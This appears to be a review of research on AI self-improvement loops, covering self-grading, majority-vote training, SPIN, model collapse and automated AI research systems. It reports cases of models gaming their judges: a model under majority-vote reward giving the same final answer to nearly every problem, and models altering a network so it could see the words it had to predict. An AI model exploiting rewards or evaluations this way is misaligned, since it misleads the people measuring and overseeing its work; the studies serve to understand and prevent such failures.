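*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, 2026) presents a growing benchmark of research-level mathematics, including unsolved problems stated so that a computer can check proposed proofs. Benchmarks like this give a prover worthwhile targets, though people still choose the problems.

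These achievements alone do not show which training loop produced them. A model's mathematical ability could come from human papers, reinforcement learning on problems written by people, problems written by models, or a combination of these. Heavy computation on a single problem can add to that ability, as it did when AlphaProof trained on variants of a problem. Crediting self-play would require comparing models trained with and without it, as Bailey and colleagues did.

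## Loops without an outside checker

Lean can check a proof, but no comparable tool can check an essay, a business plan, the choice of a research question or most other work, including most research. A loop for such tasks needs another judge, and the cheapest is the model itself.

When a model grades its own answers, no outside information about the right answer enters the loop. Grading can still help if the model identifies good answers more reliably than it writes them, because the grades turn that ability into a training signal.

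### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how large this advantage is. Let J(f) be the average true score of a model f, such as the share of its answers that are correct. A verifier g, which may be the same model with a different prompt, gives each answer y to a question x a score û_g(x, y). A rule w turns the score into a weight, for instance 1 if the score passes a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. If f[w(û_g)] stands for the model's answers after this reweighting, the generation-verification gap is

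gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

In self-improvement, the same model generates the answers (f) and scores them (g). The gap is how much filtering improves the answers before any training, and a model that imitates the filtered answers well should improve by about that much.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. When it checks its own answers, it approves 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it approves 32 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the approved answers are correct. The gap between that and the original 40% is 24 percentage points. If the model approved half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, the gap would be zero.

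The same example shows how the gap can close. Suppose the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Once it has learned to write only answers it approves of, 64% of its answers are right. It can't detect the remaining errors, so a second round removes none of them.

Song and colleagues had open models write 128 answers to each question and grade their own answers. On a set of factual questions, the largest Qwen2 model answered 41% correctly, but using the grades to select answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. A model that never learned a fact can't check answers about it either. In mathematics, the smallest models solved some of the problems, but selecting answers this way didn't improve their accuracy under nearly all grading methods.

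On 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, only models with about 70 billion parameters had a substantial gap, which is more surprising because checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while smaller models gained essentially nothing. Even when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the model can do the checking.

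With some grading methods, the gap, measured as a share of the possible improvement, grew steadily with pretraining compute. This suggests that stronger models will be better at teaching themselves. But a given verifier helped less when it graded a stronger model, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

On grade-school word problems, Song and colleagues found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds of the loop, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models also became less likely to find even one correct answer in many attempts, perhaps because they had rejected rare but correct answers.

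### Models that grade themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed a well-known loop without an outside checker in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). According to Song and colleagues, a model in this family of methods writes several answers, grades them and trains on the result. They also cite *Self-Rewarding Language Models* as an earlier case in which improvement faded after two or three rounds.

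Models tend to grade their own answers generously. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often. Newer models are still easy to mislead. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, roughly what guessing would give. Giving them explicit criteria raised it to between 64% and 84%, but someone or something then has to supply good criteria for each task.

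*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compares self-grading with grading against an answer key. Its main test used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with up to eight.

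In the simplest version, a model graded each of its solutions several times and trained to prefer the ones it usually approved. In another, it revised rejected solutions and learned from pairs in which it rejected the original but approved the revision. The table shows the accuracy of three Gemma 3 models after one round:

| Parameters | Before | Simple self-grading | Self-grading with revision | Answer key |
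|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained nothing from revision, partly because it often turned correct solutions into wrong ones. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 72% as much from revision as from the answer key, and the 12-billion-parameter model gained 87% as much. If this trend continued, a much larger model might not need the answer key for such puzzles.

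The gap was wider after further training, however. When the 4-billion-parameter model moved on to puzzles with four or five people, it reached 44.8% with self-grading and 53.3% with the answer key. Self-grading barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts, which suggests it mainly made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already solve.

The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics. After training on 20,000 varied reasoning problems, many of them hard to check automatically, the same model improved by 1.6 points on MATH problems and 2.9 points on word problems with tables, and did no better on grade-school problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not distinguish correct solutions from plausible but wrong ones, but they could not confirm this because they had no answer key for the training problems.

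### Majority votes

Another way to judge answers without an answer key is to reward those that match the model's most common answer, as R-Zero does for the problems it writes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites early results from TTRL, which used majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts at each MATH problem rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single attempt was more accurate on average than the vote among 64 had been before training.

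Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same model on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on separate competition problems. The model wrote 32 answers to each training problem, and those that matched the most common answer earned a reward of 1. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy, and on two of the collections it did about as well as training with the answer key.

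On DAPO, the hardest and largest collection, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers agreed. Longer training on the easier MATH collection led to a similar collapse.

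*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned full reward because all the other attempts at each question had also ended in 0.

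Training a model on majority votes among its own answers can make it more confident in its mistakes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote over many samples will nearly always choose the wrong one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on such votes pushes the probability of the model's likeliest answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

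There are several ways to delay or prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems, but this requires knowing the correct answers to those problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and using votes from the original model instead of the current one kept training stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance declined sharply under majority-vote training on three Qwen models, while a method that also used rephrased questions remained stable.

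### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues found that training with majority votes sometimes corrects a wrong majority, so it does more than reinforce the most common answer to each question. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and tested it on difficult problems that were not in the training set. The original model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain.

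The proposed explanation is that each training step combines the lessons from hundreds of questions. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that question, so a wrong label does little harm unless other wrong labels push in the same direction.

Random errors show why. Suppose each reward r, either 1 or 0, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value becomes

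ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Subtracting the average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε but keeps its direction. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as large as it would be with none flipped.

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They corrected it for the noise from sampling a limited number of questions. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine with the answer-key update stayed at about 1. When they flipped rewards based on answer length, it fell to 0.29 at 20% flipped and −0.13 at 31%. With majority-vote rewards, the cosine was about 1 on all five models before training, because the models' mistakes differed from question to question.

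This may also explain why training eventually collapses. A model that habitually answers 0 makes the same error on every question, so averaging over many questions reinforces the error. The experiment did not follow training as far as a collapse. Its 20 steps covered 5,120 questions, whereas performance on DAPO peaked after 6,400 to 9,600, though with a different model.

Even in this short run, training with the answer key worked better than training with majority votes. The accuracy of the most common answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with the key, but only to 77.2% with votes. The gap was much smaller for a single attempt, where accuracy rose 26 points with the key and 24 with votes. Voting taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, but was much less effective at changing that answer.

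### Human answers as the target

SPIN, a self-play method from 2024, avoids self-grading by treating human answers as correct. In each round, the previous model πₖ writes an answer y′ to a question x for which a human answer y already exists. The new model π then trains to increase

σ(β log[π(y|x) / πₖ(y|x)] − β log[π(y′|x) / πₖ(y′|x)]),

where σ is an increasing function and β sets the scale. Training makes the human answer more probable than before, relative to the model's own. If it doubles the probability of y and halves that of y′, the expression inside σ rises from 0 to about 1.39β.

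Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that SPIN amounts to a game in which one player learns to tell human answers from the model's and the other changes the model to make that harder. The game ends when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, so SPIN is a form of imitation despite the self-play. They also point out that some human answers are no better than the model answers they are paired with. Training on those pairs gives the wrong signal, and such pairs would become more common as models overtook the people who wrote the answers.

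The formula also shows why SPIN's training signal runs out. If y′ is identical to y, the two terms cancel, and the expression stays at zero whatever the model learns. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, found that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then declined. Their own method scores human and generated answers separately, so its signal does not disappear in this way. It was more stable than SPIN and raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 37.7% to 46.0%. But Wang and colleagues also prove that their method can at best match the human answers, which is the same limit SPIN has.

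### Retraining on unfiltered text

In the simplest loop, a model trains on text it has written, with no judge. Repeating this can cause model collapse, in which each generation is worse than the last. Much of the evidence for collapse came from small models, so it left open whether more capable models would do better.

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. The model started each text from nothing in some runs, and from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document in others.

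The average score on six standard tests never rose above its starting point. After three rounds, it had fallen from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger one. In one run, the larger model was slightly better at predicting its original training text after the first round, but by the third it was worse than at the start. Selecting text by its predictability to the model did not help either.

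These are small declines, not a sudden breakdown. The researchers also trained both models on a billion tokens of real text to check their training settings. The smaller model improved but the larger one did not, so the larger model's failure to gain from its own text is less informative. It still scored slightly lower after training on its own text than after training on real text. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on the selection procedures people design. Their results fit that view, but they did not test any of those more elaborate procedures.

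### Multi-Agent Self-Supervision

The most promising recent result comes from open-ended research tasks. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do the work, judge it and improve the way it was organised. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a plan for a team of copies of itself, specifying each copy's role, what it reports back and the order of work.
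2. The team carries out a research task. The model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan, and this repeats several times.
3. The team runs the best plan 18 times, and the model ranks the results in a tournament.
4. The model trains on the records of the top 15 runs, without seeing the plan that produced them.

The training tasks came from GPT-5.5, another company's model, and eight of these tasks supplied the data for the first cycle. The model itself was always the judge in the loop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared results afterwards, but the main training did not use their verdicts.

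After two cycles, the model's score per token of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four public research benchmarks. Some of this came from shorter output. On DSBench, a set of data-modelling tasks, the score itself rose by only 2%. The table shows the scores without the adjustment for length, along with two software benchmarks:

| | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench (machine learning papers), score out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
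| Papers finished | 31 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| AstaBench (research reports), checklist items met | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Reports finished | 60 of 120 | 69 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
| Checklist items met in finished reports | 10.5% | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
| DSBench, normalised score | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
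| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

On MLR-Bench and AstaBench, the model's scores rose because it finished more papers and reports, and an unfinished one scores zero. The finished ones did not score higher on average. Quality may still have improved if the later models finished harder tasks that the original model abandoned, and finishing is itself a skill in long projects. But the benchmarks provide little evidence that the model otherwise became a better researcher, and the two software scores fell slightly.

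Delegation may not explain the gains either. The trained model often delegated work to copies of itself on tasks like those in training, but never on MLR-Bench.

Other results are more encouraging. On three research tasks that the model had not trained on, the outside judges preferred its work to the original model's in 53.9% of comparisons after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Its verdicts also agreed with theirs more often, rising from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it had trained only on doing tasks, not on judging them. This kind of loop needs the model to improve at judging as well as at the tasks, and it did, at least by the standards of two other AI models.

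Unlike a single cycle, two cycles can show that an improved model can run the loop again and benefit from it, but they can't show whether the gains would continue. Yu and colleagues describe a loop in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers it had labelled itself. Its average mathematics score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds brought little improvement or made it worse. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern, so either experiment would have looked promising if it had stopped after two rounds.

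## What limited each loop

Some loops stopped improving, while others were still improving when the researchers ended the run. The table compares the main cases. "Source of better answers" means whatever lets the loop find answers better than the model's usual ones. The run length in the Absolute Zero row comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), who ran it for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*.

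| Loop | Tasks | Judge | Source of better answers | How long it improved | Main limit | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Self-play positions | Game rules | Tree search | Whole run, ever more slowly | Unclear, perhaps network size | Algorithm to other games, networks rarely |
| KataGo | Self-play positions | Game rules | Tree search | Years, with stalls | Network size, training settings, rare positions | Poor on cyclic groups |
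| STaR | Human questions | Answer key | One attempt, or a hint | 16 rounds on addition | Questions it never solved | Longer sums |
| ReST | Human sentences | Reward model | Many samples | One Grow step, by human ratings | Judge | Not tested |
| ReST-EM | Human problems | Answer key, unit tests | 32 or 64 samples | 1 to 3 rounds | Small problem sets | Related tests |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Mostly human questions | Answer key, unit tests | 16 samples | Whole run | Not reached | New exam problems |
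| Absolute Zero | Its own code puzzles | Python interpreter | Several samples | 9 of 15 rounds | Base model, fading novelty | Mathematics, programming |
| R-Zero | Its own mathematics problems | Majority vote | Several samples | 1 to 3 rounds | Repeated problems, wrong labels | Human-written tests, later partly lost |
| AlphaProof | Translated human problems | Lean | Tree search | Whole run | Few unsolved statements left | New Olympiad problems |
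| Self-Guided Self-Play | Targets and its own easier problems | Lean | 8 samples | Over 200 rounds, slowing | Conjecturer's reward, solver's variety | Not tested |
| Majority-vote training on DAPO | Human problems | Majority vote | 32 samples | 400 to 600 steps | Exploited judge | Competition problems, then collapse |
| Self-grading on knights and knaves | Logic puzzles | The model itself | Several samples | 1 to 3 rounds | Judge | Larger puzzles |
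| Multi-Agent Self-Supervision | Another model's tasks | The model itself | Better plans, best of 18 runs | Both cycles | Not reached | More finished papers, not better ones |

### Five kinds of limit

The limits fall into five kinds, and many loops had more than one. Better methods or larger networks eased most of them, at least partly. An unreliable judge was the hardest limit to fix without outside input.

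Tasks can run out or lose variety. This was clearest in R-Zero, whose conjecturer ended up mostly repeating earlier problems. R-Diverse kept a record of past problems, which prevented the decline over five rounds without outside data, although many of the new problems were still repeats. More outside tasks can also help. When Liang and colleagues gave SWE-growth 1,000 software issues to start from instead of 101, it improved for more rounds and its score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%. But its score on general terminal work fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

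Strong models also tend to repeat themselves. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each model produced. GPT-5.5 produced about 11 and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. The most effective way of prompting with a set of 175 example instructions produced 29.

The judge can be wrong, or the model can exploit it. The clearest case is majority voting on DAPO, where the model earned full reward by giving the same answer to nearly every problem. Votes from a frozen model kept training stable, but they can still be wrong. Qi and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 43.3% with two self-graded rounds, and a third reached 44.1% at best. When they used the answer key in the third round instead, accuracy reached 52.6%. The model could evidently learn much more from these puzzles, so its own grading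 was limiting its progress.

A self-play loop can fail even with a perfect answer checker. In Self-Guided Self-Play, Lean checked every proof correctly, but without a guide the conjecturer still exploited its reward for difficulty. According to research described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), whether self-play collapses depends on which data enters training and what ties the reward to reality. If either fails, collapse is the default outcome.

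Sometimes the policy never samples a success. GPT-2 could not get started with STaR even on addition, and fixing this took a more capable pretrained model. If the model can solve easier versions of a problem, a better method may be enough. Self-Guided Self-Play solved nearly a tenth of the targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. Bailey and colleagues found that, among the last 300 targets the method solved, more of the easier problems written for a target became suitable for training as the solver got closer to solving it. We would expect this if the easier problems served as stepping stones, but general improvement in the solver could produce the same pattern.

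A network can also be too small. The clearest example is Connect Four, where larger networks levelled off at a higher strength than smaller ones with the same rules and search. The evidence for language models is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed network can absorb only a limited amount of structure from the data it generates, so a loop can last only if the network is enlarged or allowed to reason for longer. That is plausible, but the answer-key result of Qi and colleagues shows that a loop can level off well before its network reaches that limit.

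Finally, the policy's outputs can become less varied. When this happened to the solver in Self-Guided Self-Play, the conjecturer earned too little reward to learn. A different training formula fixed this without outside data.

### Sharpening

Several researchers have proposed general explanations for why such loops level off. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement without outside feedback as sharpening, in which training on the answers a model rates highest makes those answers its usual ones.

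In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the base model π gives to the whole answer. Let y* be the most probable answer to question x. Finding y* can be hard, because choosing the likeliest word at each step doesn't always lead to the likeliest answer. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1 / π(y* | x).

If y* has probability 1 in 10 on half the questions and 1 in 1,000 on the other half, C is 505, and nearly all of it comes from the second half. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this requirement if the answers share enough structure, but it still searches for y*, so it finds the same answers with fewer samples.

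Researchers sampled 50 answers per question and trained models on the most probable one. This raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by 19% on MATH, relative to its original level, but by only 2% on grade-school problems. Choosing from more samples sometimes reduced accuracy, partly because short answers tend to be more probable and to leave out the reasoning.

Sharpening fits the self-grading and majority-vote loops well. It explains why the gains come early, because once the model usually answers y*, another round adds no new target. A similar pattern can appear even with an exact checker. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used a small programming language for transforming strings, whose interpreter both created solved problems and checked the model's solutions. Performance rose from round to round without accelerating. In every run, the base model overtook the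 trained one when both had many attempts.

The sharpening theory does not fit AlphaZero, which started from random play. Its first network had no hidden tendency toward good moves for training to sharpen, so the rules and the search had to supply the information about which moves were good.

### The solver-verifier gap

Sharpening describes where a loop ends up but not how quickly it gets there. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the speed with two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answers it selects from several attempts. The gap between them, G = U_s − U_v, drives the improvement of both:

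dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, and k and b set how strongly the gap drives learning. The model assumes that the solver improves faster, so the gap shrinks and progress slows. The solver's uncertainty then follows an exponential curve,

U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + A·e^(−k(α−β)t),

where U_s(∞) is the final level and A is the total improvement.

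Suppose the solver's uncertainty, U_s, starts at 100 and the verifier's, U_v, at 60, b is 0, and the solver improves twice as fast as the verifier. Both level off at 20. If the gap between them halves every two rounds, the solver's uncertainty is 60 after two rounds, 40 after four and 30 after six. If the verifier didn't improve at all, the solver would stop at 60. A verifier that learns alongside the solver can therefore let the solver improve much further, though the solver still reaches a limit.

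Phi-4-mini's uncertainty closely followed exponential curves over ten rounds. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH and from 73% to 89% for grade-school problems.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. On MATH, this raised Phi-4-mini's score by 1.2 points and Llama-3.2-3B's by 3.4. On grade-school problems it made little difference, probably because both small models had already reached 89% and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91%. Whether the outside answers came early or late mattered little, as the theory predicts.

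The curve resembles the shrinking gains of B-STaR and HSIR, but it can't turn downwards, so it doesn't fit R-Zero, ReST-EM on programming or majority voting, which all got worse after their peaks. Uncertainty is also a poor substitute for correctness, since a model can be very confident in a wrong answer.

### Learnable information gain

Wang and colleagues try to explain the decline as well as the plateau. They measure how much the data from each round, Dₜ, differs from the previous round's data:

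gain = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁),

where L is the average prediction error of a small language model that has just trained on Dₜ₋₁. If the small model fits the old data perfectly, this equals

KL(pₜ‖pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁),

where pₜ is the distribution of the data in round t. The first term measures how far the data has moved, and the entropies H measure the change in its variety.

Accuracy rises while the gain is positive and levels off as the gain approaches zero. After that, further training acts like self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate its own most confident output. For example, a model might choose between three correct methods with probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the setting Wang and colleagues used, favours likely choices and changes these to about 80%, 18% and 2%. If the model learns the new probabilities exactly and repeats the process,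 they become 89%, 11% and 0.4%, so the third method almost disappears even though it is correct.

The researchers ran six loops for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. The plain loop had no special method for selecting data or shaping the reward. Accuracy on held-out MATH problems rose and then fell in all six:

| Loop | Best round | Accuracy at best round | Accuracy at round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 4 | 43.0% | 28.9% |
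| STaR | 9 | 45.4% | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 7 | 47.6% | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 9 | 48.3% | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 9 | 48.7% | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 8 | 49.9% | 45.5% |

In the plain loop, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% at the peak to 55.6%. The average number of distinct correct solutions per problem dropped from 2.6 to 1.4. Wang and colleagues say this loop checked solutions against an answer key, so wrong labels should not be the cause.

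The gain dropped below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before each peak, which makes it a useful warning. Stopping when it stayed that low gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% at round 15. Stopping based on accuracy on held-out problems did slightly better, at 47.0%, but required an answer key.

The measure has weaknesses as a general theory. It gives novel data a high score whether or not the data is useful. The long, artificial theorems that Self-Guided Self-Play produced without its guide would probably have scored well when they first appeared. A gain near zero also doesn't prove that the model has learned everything in its data. During KataGo's month-long stall, successive batches of games were probably very similar, yet lowering the learning rate brought a large improvement. The proof that the gain shrinks to zero assumes that successive rounds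 differ less and less, so it does not show that this happens in every loop.

### Small models and short runs

Most published plateaus for language models come from small-budget experiments that trained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters for a few rounds. A leading developer's loop might improve for much longer before it plateaus. Results are mixed in the studies that varied model size or training length.

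Larger models often gained more. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by 3.2 points in mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter model by 5.3, but both made little or no progress after the third round. Larger models also kept improving for longer in R-Zero and Tool-R0. However, Song and colleagues found that the advantage of self-checking faded at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, which is the best evidence that early plateaus are not limited to very small models.

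Longer runs don't settle what limits these loops either. Li and colleagues ran their variant of SPIN for six rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model, and its scores levelled off after the third. This fits their view of SPIN as imitation, which has a natural endpoint. Bailey and colleagues went through their target problems more than 230 times, generating over 6 billion tokens, and their solver kept solving new targets. The long run also exposed failures in the conjecturer that a short one would have missed. They did not test different model sizes, though they expect a larger conjecturer to write better problems.

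The number of rounds before performance peaks does not reliably measure a method's limit. R-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third round in the original experiment but in the ninth when Wang and colleagues used different settings.

Small experiments could also make self-improvement look more promising than it is for the best models. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that the one with the most previous training, including reinforcement learning, had the least left to gain. Leading models have already had a lot of this training. None of these studies increased model size, training length and the supply of tasks together, as a developer with a large budget could.

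## Loops run on AI research itself

Most loops that train models on self-generated data have used board positions, mathematics problems and proofs, which are easy to check. The forecast depends on a loop whose product is AI research. Since 2025, several groups have built systems meant to improve AI directly, but a system can improve AI without being such a loop.

Suppose a model assists engineers by writing faster training code, which they use to train the next model. The next model may well be better, because the same hardware can do more training, but it has learned nothing about research from its predecessor's work. In a closed loop like AlphaGo Zero's, with research in place of Go, the model might run a thousand experiments and its successor would train on the records of the ones that worked. The successor may then be better at choosing and running experiments.

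Assistance can also build on itself, since a better model makes a better assistant. But self-play and expert iteration are direct precedents only for the closed loop.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves computer programs by repeated trial and selection. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it combines a language model that writes programs with an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores them. One round goes as follows:

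1. The system picks some of the better programs from its collection and puts them in a prompt.
2. The language model writes modified versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores each one.
4. The best correct programs join the collection.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also depends on features such as a program's length and complexity. This keeps some variety in the collection, so that one early success doesn't displace all the other programs.

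*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication kernels among AlphaEvolve's uses. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on an AI chip, and training repeats such operations constantly. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up roughly 5% of the training time, so speeding it up could not have saved more than about 5%.

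This is assistance, even though Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's programs. None of the four steps changes the weights of the model that writes the programs. Progress accumulates in the collection of programs, which is specific to one problem, so the model starts the next problem no more skilled than before.

People also do much of the work, including writing the instructions, the first program and the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

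### DiscoRL

In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues automated a more fundamental part of AI research. Every reinforcement learning system needs a rule that turns experience into changes in the network's weights. Here a machine found that rule, whereas people designed the rules used to train MuZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

The method, DiscoRL, learns at two levels. A population of agents learns to play many games using the current learning rule, and an outer process adjusts the rule so that agents using it learn to score higher. The rule also determines what the agents learn to predict. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions anticipate large rewards, and others anticipate how varied the agent's choices will soon be.

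*Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the work, gives the main results. Disco57, a rule discovered on Atari games, scored an average of 13.86 on those games, where 1 is human level and the average excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the results. It beat every earlier hand-designed rule. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three game benchmarks not used to discover it. Disco103, discovered in a more varied set of environments, was stronger still.

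This transfer is much broader than that of AlphaZero's networks, because a way of learning carries over to new games more easily than a trained player does. Each agent still has to learn its new game from scratch. The agents that benefit from the new rule don't design the next one, so the loop isn't closed. All the tests used games with a score, so they leave open whether a similar search would find better rules for training language models.

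### Experiments as the judge

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, came closer to a closed loop. Language models often propose research ideas that sound convincing but fail when tried, so the researchers built a system that tests the ideas automatically. One model, the ideator, describes an idea in ordinary language. A coding model implements it by changing an existing program. A computer cluster then runs the changed program, and the result is used as the idea's score.

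The system worked on two problems:

- **Post-training.** Improve the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score is its accuracy on held-out MATH problems within a fixed training time.
- **Pretraining.** Improve the training of a text model with 124 million parameters. The score is 1 divided by the model's loss after 25 minutes on eight GPUs.

Even experiments can give misleading results. During development, models several times changed the network in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers stopped this by locking the evaluation settings and making the network predict one token at a time.

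The score also depends on which model writes the code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own post-training ideas to run, but GPT-5 got only 42% of the same ideas to run. A score of zero may therefore mean that the idea was bad or that the coding model couldn't implement it.

### Searching for ideas without training

Si and colleagues first left the ideator's weights alone and used a search like AlphaEvolve's. In each round, some prompts showed the model earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code and asked it to combine their strengths. Other prompts asked for something completely different. After ten rounds, the best results were:

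| | Starting code | Best idea from search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training: accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining: time to reach a target loss | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human score of 68.8% was the best entry from students in a Stanford course who were assigned the same problem, while the human time of 2.1 minutes is the record in a public speed contest. The search matched good students on the first problem, but its result on the second was more than nine times slower than the specialists' record.

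Learning from earlier experiments helped. With GPT-5 generating the ideas, three rounds of search on the pretraining problem clearly beat the best of 240 ideas written without feedback. But GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet levelled off early, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search continued. Sonnet reached the 69.4% in the third round with a simpler training formula and carefully tuned settings.

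Most of the other leading ideas changed the algorithm, not just its settings. Several closely resembled methods in papers from the previous three months. Si and colleagues did not assess whether any were new, but the resemblance suggests that the models could propose the kind of idea that researchers at the time considered worth publishing.

### Training the ideator

The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B to generate research ideas, using the results of its own experiments. They used the same reinforcement learning method as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 256 ideas per batch for the post-training task and 128 for the pretraining task. An idea that failed to run scored zero.

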